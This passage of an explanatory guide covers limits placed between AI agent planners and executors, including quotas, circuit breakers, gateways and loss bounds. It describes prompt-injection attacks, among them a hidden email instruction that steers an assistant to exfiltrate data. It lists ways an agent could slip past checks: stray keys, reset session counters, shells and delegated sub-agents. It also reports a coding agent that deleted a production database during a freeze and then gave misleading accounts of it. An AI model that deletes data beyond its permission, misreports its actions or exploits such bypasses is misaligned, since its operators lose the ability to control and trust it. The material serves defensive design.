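# Limits between AI planners and executors: quotas, progress caps, circuit breakers and containment

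## What planners and executors are, and how they go wrong

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing actions, such as searching a database or paying a bill, as well as by writing text. Most agents have a planner and an executor. The planner, usually the language model, turns a goal into proposed steps. The executor carries out those steps by calling tools, which are functions that reach other systems, using real credentials, the keys and passwords that a payment service or mail server accepts. The planner alone can only produce text, but the executor runs bad proposals the same way it runs good ones, and much faster than a person could. Engineers therefore place limits between the two to keep the damage within a known amount when either goes wrong.

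### One pass through the loop

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent can look up orders, issue refunds of up to $500 a call and send emails. A customer writes that a mug arrived broken. The host system, the ordinary software that runs the agent, gives the planner this message, a description of the three tools and the goal of settling the complaint under the shop's returns policy.

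The planner first proposes looking up the order. The executor queries the order system, which returns a record showing one $38 mug, delivered on Tuesday and not yet refunded. The host system adds the record to the planner's input, and the planner proposes a refund of $38. The executor calls the payment service and gets a confirmation. The host system adds that to the input too, and the planner proposes an email to the customer and then stops.

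*Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes planning in much the same way. In the guide, planning includes forming a plan, tracking it and updating it as results come in, a pattern developers call ReAct, for "reason and act". Because each result feeds the next plan, an error on one turn can affect every turn after it.

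The planner and executor may be separate agents. OWASP gives the example of a coordinating agent that assigns subtasks to specialists, where one agent plans software deployments, another monitors performance and a third handles rollbacks. But according to OWASP, most deployed agents have these capabilities built into their own software rather than exposed as independent services. In such an agent, the model returns a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and the code around the model runs the tool. "Planner" and "executor" describe roles, so a typical agent may have no component with either label.

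On a normal day the shop's agent issues 300 refunds over ten hours, or one every two minutes. They average $40 each and total $12,000. With no limit on its speed, the executor can issue ten refunds a second and match the day's count in 30 seconds. Staff need 15 minutes to react to an alarm, so whatever limits the loss during that time has to work without them.

### Four kinds of misbehaviour

The planner can be mistaken. If it is told to compensate the forty customers whose parcels were on a late van, it might select every order from that week, and each refund would be a valid call for a plausible sum. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) addresses a cruder error, in which the model invents a tool or an argument. It recommends accepting only listed tool names and validating the data in each call. These checks catch invented tools and arguments but would let all the refunds through.

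Executors can also turn one flawed decision into multiple wrong actions. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a study of attacks on the OpenClaw agent software, calls this "planner-executor coupling fan-out". In a well-known case, a single action was enough to do damage. Sotiropoulos (2026) recounts in *Agentic Security* how a coding agent on the Replit platform hallucinated a maintenance task and ran a command that deleted a production database. The agent then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion, so its own progress reports would not have alerted anyone to the problem.

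Attackers can also cause the same bad steps on purpose. A planner reads emails, web pages and documents, and a language model cannot reliably tell the text it should process from the instructions it should follow. Attackers exploit this by planting instructions in the material, which is called prompt injection. In an example that Sotiropoulos bases on EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, an attacker sends a company an email with a hidden instruction. When an employee later asks for a summary of the thread, the plan changes from summarising it to sending earlier emails and attachments outside the company. The attacker needs no password because the agent acts with the victim's permissions. Security engineers call a program in this position, with more authority than the person steering it, a confused deputy.

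For the shop, the planted text might be a line in a complaint asking for refunds on ten other orders. The resulting calls could look just like those from an honest mistake, but an attacker can adapt to the limits. Someone who learns of the $500 ceiling can ask for $499, and ask again tomorrow if today's total runs out. A planner that has misread a delivery list would not adjust its requests this way. A limit that is strict enough for accidents may therefore be too loose for attacks.

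Loops, in which the planner keeps proposing a step that changes nothing, seem to be common. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) catalogues 335 failures in agents that operate graphical interfaces. A missing check on progress affected 26 applications, 65% of the sample, with an average of 3.08 cases in each, or about 80 of the 335 failures. In one application, the agent opened a dropdown menu and then took a screenshot to see the options. Taking the screenshot closed the menu, so the agent opened it again, and nothing in the code would have ended the cycle. The 65% is the share of applications that contain the defect, and the share of runs that get stuck could be far lower.

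A loop costs money even when the repeated step is harmless, because each turn usually sends the whole conversation back to the model, and providers charge by the token (a fragment of text, often a short word). In *Preventing Cascading Failures in AI Agents*, Velida uses his own health-data chatbot, a hobby project, as an example. An overloaded database refuses requests, and the agent keeps trying variations. After 50 tool calls, the user gets only an error message, and Velida estimates that he would owe roughly $2. The user then tries again, and the cycle restarts.

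The last kind of misbehaviour can occur even when the plan is sound. For example, the planner proposes a $38 refund and the payment service pays it, but the confirmation gets lost on the way back. The executor's retry rule sends the call again, and the customer receives $76. Retry rules like this are standard. The Microsoft library that Velida recommends retries three times by default after a temporary server error. This is harmless when the call reads someone's step count, but on a refund call the same default could pay a customer four times if each payment went through and only the reply failed.

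An executor can also perform a step once but get it wrong. *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) summarises MAS-FIRE, which tests multi-agent systems by injecting faults into them. MAS-FIRE's fifteen fault types separate a plan that can't be executed from faults in an individual call (the wrong tool, a wrong parameter value or a wrongly formatted parameter). This boundary is less firm in practice, because in many agents the model that plans also fills in the parameters. Whether a $380 refund for a $38 mug is the planner's fault or the executor's then depends on where the designer drew the line between them.

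One of these faults can lead to another. If the executor reports a lost confirmation as a failure, the planner may propose the refund again, turning a repeated step into a loop. A limit that works only after someone has diagnosed the cause would act too late to protect the shop.

### The limits and their names

A component's blast radius is everything it can damage after it starts misbehaving and before something outside it stops it. For the refund agent, that includes the money it can pay out, the customers it can email and the order records it can expose.

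A quota limits the calls, money, tokens, records or recipients allowed per action or per period. The shop's $500 ceiling is a quota per action. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises adding budgets per task and per day, and a cap on tool calls per session.

A progress cap limits how much work an agent may do without verified progress towards its goal. Progress counts as verified when the host system confirms a milestone with its own check, such as finding a refund in the payment records. A report from the model or a tool does not count.

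A circuit breaker is a switch that blocks calls when a warning signal passes a threshold, and restores them under set conditions. In Microsoft's *TokenOps*, a tool for controlling what agents spend, a breaker that has tripped refuses every later call in the same run until an operator resumes it. (In research on model training, "circuit breakers" also names an unrelated technique for making models refuse harmful requests.)

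Containment is any measure that keeps damage from spreading once misbehaviour has begun or a limit has stopped the work. For example, the shop might withdraw the executor's payment credentials and hold any queued emails.

None of the four limits makes the others unnecessary. If a mistaken plan sends out hundreds of successful refunds, a circuit breaker that watches for errors won't stop it, and neither will a progress cap, because every refund appears in the payment records as work done. Only a quota on money or on the number of refunds catches that case. But a quota generous enough for a busy day lets a stuck agent use up its whole allowance, whereas a progress cap would stop it after a handful of steps. All three can halt an agent while leaving its half-finished work in place.

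### OWASP's recommendation

The *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, which OWASP (2025) published on December 9, 2025 after work with more than 100 contributors, advises combining these limits at this point. Its entries are coded ASI01 to ASI10. ASI08, Cascading Failures, covers failures in which, as Velida quotes the entry, a first malfunction in one agent or component triggers a chain of others. The entry is about how a fault spreads, whatever started it, so it suits limits that apply whatever the cause. Because faults spread, incidents often fall under more than one entry. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of documented agent failures, assigns OWASP's codes to 451 incidents, and 350 of them have more than one code.

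Velida goes through each of the ten guidelines in the OWASP entry. Four concern design. Developers should assume that the model, its tools and outside sources will fail; isolate agents and give them few privileges; issue short-lived credentials for each task, with a rule check before high-impact calls; and separate planning from execution with an external policy engine, so that a corrupt plan does not lead directly to harmful actions. Other guidelines cover checkpoints or human review for high-risk outputs, throttling when commands spread unusually fast, and comparing the agent's decisions with a baseline to detect gradual drift. OWASP also asks developers to replay recorded actions before loosening any policy and to keep tamper-evident logs.

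The remaining guideline is to use blast-radius guardrails, "such as quotas, progress caps, circuit breakers between planner and executor". SecureFlag's *Cascading Failures Vulnerability in LLM*, a security-training page that paraphrases the ten guidelines, lists the same three measures in the same place. Containment comes under the guideline on isolation, whose stated aim is to contain the spread of a failure.

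SecureFlag describes a scenario very similar to the shop's. An attacker slips an instruction into a planner's input, and the planner produces unsafe steps that look reasonable. Executors run those steps automatically, affecting refunds, permissions and software deployments, and retries multiply the effects.

The guideline is one sentence long. It sets no thresholds and defines none of its terms, so two teams could both claim to follow ASI08 and have quite different protection. Practitioners have interpreted it in their own ways. Velida uses "progress cap" for a rule that no query may span more than 365 days. By the definition given earlier, that rule is a quota, because it limits the size of a request rather than progress towards a goal. He also notes that his chatbot still lacks a token budget and a per-session counter of tool calls.

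The entry is based on expert consensus. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced the list and named a real incident or exploit for six of the ten entries, but not for Cascading Failures. Sotiropoulos's later slides illustrate it with a hypothetical example in which a detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, and the defence agents downstream accept the alert and shut systems down. The reasoning behind the guideline is sound enough, and limits of this kind have a long record in ordinary software, but the entry's prestige is little evidence of how well they work on agents.

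OWASP keeps a separate list for applications built on language models, and two of its entries describe related risks. Excessive Agency concerns systems that have more functions, permissions or freedom to act than their task requires. Unbounded Consumption concerns uncapped use of the model and the bills and outages that result. They rank third and sixth in the edition that OWASP (2026) released in August. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security vendor Invicti, puts them at sixth and tenth in the previous edition and reports that Unbounded Consumption now centres on cost asymmetry, where a cheap request triggers expensive work. A month after releasing the list, OWASP (2026) announced that it had also taken over the Agent Control Standard, a project on enforcing rules while an agent runs.

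ASI08 places its limits "between planner and executor". In the single-program design, which OWASP describes as the usual one, the only thing between them may be a function call. The shop's developers would have to create a boundary there before they could put a quota on it.

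## Where a limit has to sit to be enforced

The $38 refund for the broken mug passes through several pieces of software, and the shop could write its $500 ceiling into any of them. The planner reads a prompt and proposes the refund. The agent's own code parses the proposal, and the executor attaches a credential and makes the call. The call may then go through a gateway, a server that forwards only the calls its rules allow to the tools. The payment provider then moves the money. A limit closer to the payment provider is harder to get around, but the software there has less information about the reason for the payment.

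### From the prompt to the payment provider

Suppose the shop adds "never refund more than $500" to the prompt. The model will probably propose large refunds less often, because the prompt is part of its input. If oversized proposals fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, a shop with 300 refunds a day will see about one a month instead of three a day. But nothing in the prompt limits the size of that one. If the model proposes $5,000, the code that runs the tool receives a well-formed request and has no limit to check it against.

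Prompt injection can make a model less likely to obey a limit written in its prompt. In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted actor because injected text and hallucinations can both defeat a system prompt. OpenAI's guide for corporate security teams, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), calls instructions alone a weak defence.

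A check in the agent's own code filters what executes, so it blocks a $5,000 refund however the model came to propose it. It also has access to the most information, because the host system holds the complaint, the plan and every earlier result. But an agent that writes and executes scripts in the same process may be able to overwrite the check, and a developer who adds a second refund function may forget to copy the check into it. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) built a checker whose core logic has been mathematically proved, but they warn that their boundary inside a Python process does not isolate arbitrary Python code.

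The planner's scripts can't easily reach a check inside the executor if the executor runs as a separate process. The executor has the tool name, arguments and result of each call, but often not the conversation. The check also has to run on every attempt. If the executor checks a $38 refund once and its retry rule then sends it four times, the ledger shows $38 while the customer may receive $152. Even if every attempt is checked, the limit runs in the same program as the component it is supposed to restrain, so one bug could disable both.

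A gateway puts the check in a separate service. When a developer attaches a policy to AWS's AgentCore Gateway, it blocks every tool call that no rule permits. For a refund, the gateway receives a signed token identifying the user, along with the tool's name, the order number and the amount. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* has a sample rule for nearly the shop's case, in which only a user named John may issue refunds and the amount must be under 500. (AWS describes the requirement as "$500 or less", so the rule would wrongly refuse a refund of exactly $500.)

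The planner can't alter the user's identity, which comes from the signed token, but it writes the order number and the amount. Whether a rule works therefore depends on where the gateway gets the values it checks. A rule against refunds larger than the order's price works if the gateway looks up the price in the order system. But if the planner supplies the price as another argument, it could invent a price of $500, and the rule would allow a $500 refund for the mug.

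The payment provider handles every refund, whether it comes from the agent, a script or an employee on the provider's website. It also has the record of the original charge, so it can refuse to return $380 on a $38 sale. OpenAI advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, and gives payment thresholds as an example. But a provider can't tell whether a $38 refund responds to a real complaint. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to pay for the renewal. The payment could be within the limits on vendor and amount even though nobody had asked the agent to enter into a contract. The shop would do best to set a hard ceiling on refunds at the payment provider and keep its rules about who deserves one in its own software, which has access to the order and the complaint.

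### The reference monitor

Operating system designers worked on the same problem half a century ago. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a panel's report to the Air Force, recommended building on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the first program's user may do.

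Anderson set three conditions: the mechanism must be tamper-proof, it must always run, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anyone who can alter the mechanism can remove the protection. Any program that skips the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamper-proof and testable. If the mechanism is too large to verify, nobody has grounds for certifying the system as secure.

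He applied the conditions to the Honeywell 635 computer. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs relied on the operating system for input and output. Most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always run. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Testers had also broken into it repeatedly.

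For the shop, "always run" means that no refund can reach the payment provider without going through the check. "Tamper-proof" means that neither the planner nor any script it writes can edit the rules, the ledger or the checking code. A rule that compares a number with 500 is small enough to verify, unlike a second language model that approves or rejects each proposal, which nobody can test on every input. Such reviewers are common, according to *Tether* (2026), which presents a monitor for command-line agents. OpenAI accepts them for flagging unclear cases, but never as the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

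Fixed rules outside the model are now the dominant defence in research, according to *ConfGuard* (2026), a study of agents for industrial maintenance. One system it cites, CaMeL, plans from the user's trusted request alone and runs the plan in a restricted interpreter. CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of tests for agents, so an agent under strict outside control can still do most of its work.

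*Causality Laundering* (2026) applies Anderson's conditions to ARM, a proxy between a model and its tools. ARM runs in a separate process from the model, and its four layers of rules are simple enough to test one at a time. It checks every call only because the deployment has no other path to the tools. The shop has to arrange its network and credentials to ensure the same, because installing a product won't close the other paths.

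Many systems divide the check between two components. A decision point applies the policy to the proposed call, and an enforcement point allows or blocks the call. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a product in which a policy engine makes the decision and the gateway enforces it. This lets several gateways share one set of rules, but a correct decision has no effect if the gateway doesn't enforce it. AWS offers a log-only mode, in which the gateway records the engine's decisions without acting on them. This mode is useful for testing a new limit, but a refund cap left in log-only mode after the test won't block any refunds.

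### Credentials and the ledger

The check runs every time only if the planner has no credential it can use directly with the payment provider. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use a particular object. A payment key works much like a capability, because an ordinary provider accepts a valid key whichever program sends it. A planner with a copy of the key could use it in any tool that sends web requests and bypass the gateway. OpenAI recommends storing keys in a credential manager that issues short-lived keys for each task and keeps them out of the agent's context, the text that the model reads.

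The planner must also be unable to write to the ledger, since an agent that can edit its own total can get around the limit. In Shivakumar and colleagues' system, the agent may request tool calls but can't change the policy or issue approvals. The checker deducts from the quota before the tool runs and doesn't restore the amount if the call fails. In the shop example, where the confirmation was lost, the first $38 would stay on the ledger even though the executor had reported a failure.

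An agent may also be able to reset its total without editing the ledger. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes rules that count calls or keep a running total within a session. The gateway records the events, but the calling application chooses the session ID, and a new ID starts a new count. A planner that can open sessions can therefore reset its own total. Similarly, if the shop allows $500 per conversation and opens a session for each one, an attacker who starts twenty conversations can get $10,000. AWS suggests a stable ID per user for limits that span conversations. Editing the rules also resets the count, because the gateway ends the sessions in progress and their replacements start with an empty history.

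These counts also depend on identifying the caller. On a gateway without authentication, everyone who supplies the same session ID shares one history. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* describes such policies as "advisory only". They can still cap total calls in a session but can't give each caller a separate allowance.

### Routes around the check

A gateway applies its rules only to the traffic it receives. If the shop gives it a new payment key but leaves the old one in a configuration file, an agent that can read the file can use the old key to reach the payment system directly. The gateway's logs would still look normal. The shop can prevent this by cancelling the old key.

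Limits are harder to enforce on general-purpose tools. Anderson thought a database query system could be reasonably secure on the machines of his day if its users could only send queries and not write programs. An agent with a shell, a tool that runs any command it receives, can write programs. OpenAI warns that a shell with unrestricted network access can bypass controls at higher levels. A browser tool has the same weakness. An agent logged in to the payment provider's website could issue a refund with a few clicks, and a gateway in front of the browser tool might receive only the positions of those clicks on the page.

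With some tools, a gateway can tell what a call will do only by interpreting its arguments. It can apply a limit to an `issue_refund` call with an amount of 380, but if the tool is `http_request` and its argument is a block of text, it would have to work out what the text will do. Since July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to call tools, has required headers that name the method and the tool, as InfoQ reports in *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). Gateways can therefore identify the tool from the header, but a generic tool's name gives little idea of what the call does. The shop is better off giving the agent a refund tool that takes an order number and an amount, and no general web tool.

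If an agent needs a shell, the check can move down to the operating system. *Tether* infers actions such as reading, copying and uploading from system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor at the point where data enters and leaves the host machine, so that it covers every channel. Neither relies on tool names, but a monitor at that level has to infer the purpose of an action, and whether the action is authorised can depend on an intention that nobody wrote down. According to *Kairos*, a monitor that can only allow or block must then err towards blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through.

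Work that a planner delegates to a sub-agent can also escape a limit. When one AWS component calls another, the platform passes along a signed token with the session ID and the original caller's identity, so later calls count towards the same total. If the chain of calls runs through a server the shop runs itself, the shop has to write code to forward the token. AWS's session-based rules also don't cover requests between a gateway and an agent hosted in another account or region. A refund agent that delegated payments to such a sub-agent could spend money without adding to the refund agent's total.

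### When the check fails

A policy engine can crash, time out or lose contact with its ledger. The system then either fails closed, blocking every action it can't check, or fails open, letting actions through unchecked. AWS's gateway fails closed in at least one case, rejecting any request without a session ID when a policy depends on session history.

Failing closed can turn a small bug into a large outage. On June 12, 2025, requests to Google Cloud failed around the world because of a fault in Service Control, the program that checks them against quotas and other policies. Ventrata, a customer whose checkout and payments were disrupted, reproduced Google's account in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Two weeks earlier, Google had added a quota check that did not handle errors properly. On the day of the outage, a policy change with blank fields reached every region within seconds,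 and Service Control crashed whenever it read them. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and had switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. One large region still took up to 2 hours 40 minutes to recover, because restarting copies of Service Control overloaded a database they all relied on.

A crash in a check that every request must pass has the same effect as a refusal, even though Google had not meant to block those requests. Google promised to redesign Service Control to fail open. Failing open has risks too, as another Google incident showed a month later. According to the report copied in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), someone disconnected the wrong network switch and cut off part of the system that controls the network. The network kept running, as designed, but its layout then changed, so the information it was using went out of date and customers lost traffic.

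The shop's refund check should fairly clearly fail closed. If it fails closed for 2 hours 40 minutes on a normal day, 80 customers wait for refunds worth $3,200 in total. If it fails open while a faulty executor is issuing ten refunds a second at the usual $40, the shop pays out $3,200 in eight seconds. As *Kairos* points out, an effect on an outside party becomes irreversible as soon as it is sent, which applies to emails as well as payments. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to break the check, because anyone who found a malformed request that crashed the policy engine could switch off the limit.

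Failing open is defensible when a few unchecked actions would do little harm but stopping them would do a lot. Google's case fits because its check screened ordinary customer requests worldwide, most of which would have passed. The shop might reasonably let order lookups continue while the gateway is down so staff can still answer customers. But those records contain personal data, so the executor would need a small fixed allowance of its own, say 50 lookups, after which it stops until the gateway returns.

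## How much damage a set of limits still allows

Even if every refund goes through a working check, the shop can still lose money, because a limit allows anything below it. The shop can calculate its largest possible loss in advance from a few numbers, most of which it sets itself.

### The loss bound

For one kind of action, the loss is at most the number of actions the agent can take before something stops it, multiplied by the largest harm one action can do. If N is the number and h is the harm, an agent with several kinds of action has this bound:

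total loss ≤ N₁ × h₁ + N₂ × h₂ + N₃ × h₃ + …

The calculation assumes that the misbehaving component uses its whole allowance and does as much harm as it can each time. Most faults would do less harm, but the shop can't know whether it will face an honest mistake or an attack. The bound doesn't depend on how likely a failure is, which is hard to estimate for a language model.

Without a quota, N is the executor's speed multiplied by the reaction time, which runs from the first bad action until something blocks the next one. The shop's staff need 15 minutes after an alarm to block further refunds, so if the alarm sounds ten minutes after the first bad refund, the reaction time is 25 minutes. People may be too slow to help at all. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reports an allegation that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second.

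### The refund agent's bound

The shop's executor can issue ten refunds a second, which makes 9,000 in 15 minutes. At $500 each, they cost $4.5 million.

Suppose the shop adds a token bucket, a counter of permits unrelated to the tokens a model reads. The bucket holds 20 permits, each refund uses one, and one returns every minute. A runaway executor can issue 20 refunds at once and 15 more over the next 15 minutes, which makes 35 refunds worth $17,500. If the shop also lowers the ceiling per refund to $100, it can lose at most $3,500. A quota of $2,000 on all refunds in any 60 minutes lowers the maximum loss further.

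| Limits in force | Most refunds in 15 minutes | Largest loss | Legitimate work blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 per refund | 9,000 | $4,500,000 | Refunds over $500 |
| Token bucket added | 35 | $17,500 | Part of a sudden rush |
| Ceiling lowered to $100 | 35 | $3,500 | Refunds over $100 |
| $2,000 an hour added | 35 | $2,000 | Refunds late in a very busy hour |

The token bucket removes more than 99% of the possible loss. It blocks almost nothing on a normal day because it allows 60 refunds an hour in the long run and the shop usually issues 30. It would cause delays if a courier lost a van with 60 parcels and staff approved all the refunds together. Twenty refunds would go out immediately, and the last customer would wait 40 minutes.

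The $100 ceiling affects customers every day. If one refund in twenty is for more than $100, staff have to handle 15 a day themselves. The hourly quota covers 50 refunds of average size. If a faulty batch of mugs brings 60 complaints in an hour, the last ten customers have to wait.

The hourly quota can also block honest customers after an attack. At $100 a refund, a runaway executor uses up the $2,000 quota in two seconds, and nobody else can get a refund until those payments drop out of the window an hour later. On a normal day, that would affect about 30 customers. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the shop could do this repeatedly, and the loss bound doesn't include the cost of that disruption.

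These figures cover 15 minutes. If an attacker's refunds look ordinary enough not to trigger an alarm, the hourly quota allows about $20,000 over a ten-hour day, more than the $12,000 the shop normally pays out. The shop therefore needs a daily quota too. A $15,000 limit would leave room for a day 25% busier than usual.

### Actions between checks

A quota is exact only if the system checks it before every action. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia et al., 2026) proves a version of the loss bound for agents that run unattended for many rounds. Its controller counts the irreversible actions that break its rules and halts the agent when the count reaches a budget, B. It checks the count after each piece of work, which may contain up to m such actions. The count can be B − 1 before the last piece of work and rise by m during it, so the agent can take at most B + m − 1 of these actions.

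If the shop set a budget of 20 bad refunds and checked it after batches of up to ten, as many as 29 could go out. If it checked before each refund, m would be 1 and at most 20 could go out. These maximums don't depend on the number of rounds, because the count never resets. If it reset each round, 100 rounds would allow 100 times as many bad refunds.

The proof assumes that every irreversible action goes through the controller and that the rules can detect a bad one. A refund for a mug that never broke may satisfy every rule, and then only a reviewer, such as a second model, could catch it. For these cases, Wu and colleagues add m/δ to the bound, where δ is the lowest chance that the reviewer detects the problem in a given round. With one action per round (m = 1) and a 10% chance of detection (δ = 0.1), that adds ten actions. The added term is an average, so a shop could lose more.

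*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, proposes a budget that covers tool calls, tokens, time and risk. The first three are running totals, and none of them limits the money paid out, because 35 tool calls could be 35 order lookups or 35 refunds of $500.

The risk part caps the probability that a proposed change breaks a policy. Because the cap applies to each change separately, harm can still accumulate. With a cap of 1% and 300 changes a day, an agent could break policy three times a day on average. The probability also has to be estimated from a chosen set of test incidents, and an attack may look nothing like them.

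Bilal and colleagues offer their equations as a shared vocabulary and don't claim to prove that any real system satisfies them. They warn that a budget guarantees an end to the work only if its counters never go down, its limits are finite and its stop rules take effect. In their sample procedure, the counters advance only when the plan contains a tool call, so a planner that keeps returning empty plans could run forever.

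### Knight Capital's unconnected limit

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had a limit on the account where its largest trading error accumulated, but nothing enforced it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, describes how, on August 1, 2012, Knight's order router kept repeating orders that it had already filled. The router splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. From 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

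A technician had missed one of eight servers when installing new code. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched the old function on. The function had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was full. Knight moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so on the missed server it did not stop when an order was full.

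The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on the size of a single order would probably have blocked few of them. A cap on the total would have worked much better. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. Staff watched positions through a tool that fell behind when trading was heavy and didn't display the limits or send automatic alerts.

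Knight ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion. If they grew steadily, they passed $2 million in about one second. A $2 million position that lost the same percentage of its value would have cost roughly $140,000.

Knight's staff didn't shorten the reaction time much either. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent them 97 emails identifying the fault, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. During the incident, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers as well. An attempted repair can increase the speed, so a bound based on speed and reaction time can fail.

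The rule Knight broke requires brokers to block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset total, as well as individual orders that have an unreasonable size or price or appear to be duplicates. Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### When one action is enough

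A quota on the number of actions is little help if the first action is ruinous. In July 2025, for example, the Replit agent deleted a production database while Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with the agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that a freeze on changes was in force. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters and could reach the live data because development and production shared one database. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him that was impossible.

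A quota of one deletion a day would have allowed the whole loss. Replit responded by separating the two databases, and the agent now reads live data through a read-only copy, according to Replit's documentation. The agent can't delete anything by that route, but the newest records take a short time to appear in the copy.

A single action can also do more harm than it seems to. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, describes how an agent working for PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms, deleted the company's production database in April 2026 with one call to the hosting provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds. The call also destroyed the recent backups, because they were on the same storage volume, and the newest usable backup was three months old. In a post quoted in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the founder complained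 that Railway hadn't asked for confirmation.

Some actions have no maximum harm. Wang and Saxena's *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) rates 26 systems in which language models trade options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. In one example, a trader sells a contract that may oblige it to buy 100 shares at $100 each, and buys another that lets it sell them at $95. It can lose at most $400 with the second contract and $9,900 without it. A limit of one contract sold per order would allow the trade either way. If the trader instead promises to deliver shares that it doesn't own, its loss has no upper limit, because the share price can keep rising.

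Wang and Saxena found that 13 of the 26 systems could reach an unlimited loss, including six of the eight interfaces supplied by brokers. Of the 22 systems that could place orders, ten enforced some limit outside the model before a trade, but only four calculated the maximum loss and capped it. The ratings come from public documentation and code rather than live trades, and the sample isn't random, so these proportions may not hold for trading agents in general. But the ratings do show that a broker can limit an order's size without limiting its possible loss.

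An action like this needs a limit on the harm each use can do, such as a maximum loss per order. If the designer can't set one, a person can approve each action, and N becomes the number of bad requests the person lets through. Approval suits rare actions, since a person approving 300 a day will probably stop reading them closely. The designer can also replace the action with a reversible one. If the shop gave its agent a tool for deleting customer accounts, the tool could hide each account for 30 days before erasing it.

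### Limits stated as a floor

For some resources, the amount left matters more than the number of actions. A floor sets the minimum that must remain, such as 80 servers. A well-known example is the failure of Amazon's storage service, S3, across one US region on February 28, 2017. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an engineer investigating a slow billing system entered a command to remove a few servers, but one input was wrong and the command removed many more.

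The engineer had permission to run the command and was following an established procedure, so an identity check wouldn't have helped. The removed servers also supported two other parts of S3, one that locates every stored object and one that assigns space to new ones. Both needed a full restart. The command ran at 9:37 a.m., and S3 didn't return to normal until 1:54 p.m.

AWS changed the tool to remove servers more slowly, which gives people time to notice a mistake, and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. The capacity rule has to cover every subsystem that depends on the servers, because a minimum for the billing system alone could have allowed the same outage.

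Unlike a quota, a floor adjusts to the number of servers still running. If a service has 100 servers and needs 80, the floor allows 20 removals. If faults have already reduced it to 85, the floor allows only five, but a quota of 20 removals a day would still let it fall to 65. The floor depends on an up-to-date count, however. Two commands that both read a count of 81 could each remove a server and leave 79, so the system has to reserve each removal before checking the next.

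Floors can also protect data. Railway would have blocked the PocketOS call if it had required every deletion to leave a recent backup on a separate volume.

### Harms without a price and agents that fail together

The loss bound adds up harms, so they need a common unit. Refunds and model charges are both in dollars, but a customer's home address has no agreed price. If the shop valued each exposed record at $1, 2,000 exposed records would count the same as its $2,000 refund loss, and few of its customers would agree with that. Stating a separate bound for each kind of harm makes more sense, for example $2,000 in refunds, 40 emails and 200 customer records. Even separate bounds don't work for a secret such as a payment key, where the only safe number of leaks is zero because one email can reveal the whole key.

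A company with several agents also has to add up their possible losses. Suppose the shop grows to five refund agents, each with its own $2,000 hourly quota. It can then lose up to $10,000 in an hour. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) points out that agents using the same model can fail together, because one update from the vendor can change all of them at once. If each agent instead failed independently on one day in 1,000, all five would almost never fail on the same day. The paper recommends a ceiling on the combined exposure of agents that share a model, monitored across the group.

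Model charges add up in the same way. *SPOQ* (2026), which describes a system for running coding agents in parallel, reports that one runaway agent used about $15 of tokens before anyone detected it. It estimates that uncontrolled failures across ten or more agents could cost over $100 an hour.

If each of the shop's five agents normally pays out $1,200 an hour, together they pay out $6,000. Their busiest hours are unlikely to coincide, so a shared ceiling of $7,500 an hour would seldom delay a real customer, and it would cut the worst case from $10,000 to $7,500. The shop should also keep the separate $2,000 quotas, because without them one runaway agent could pay out the full $7,500.

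## Quotas on calls, money and tokens

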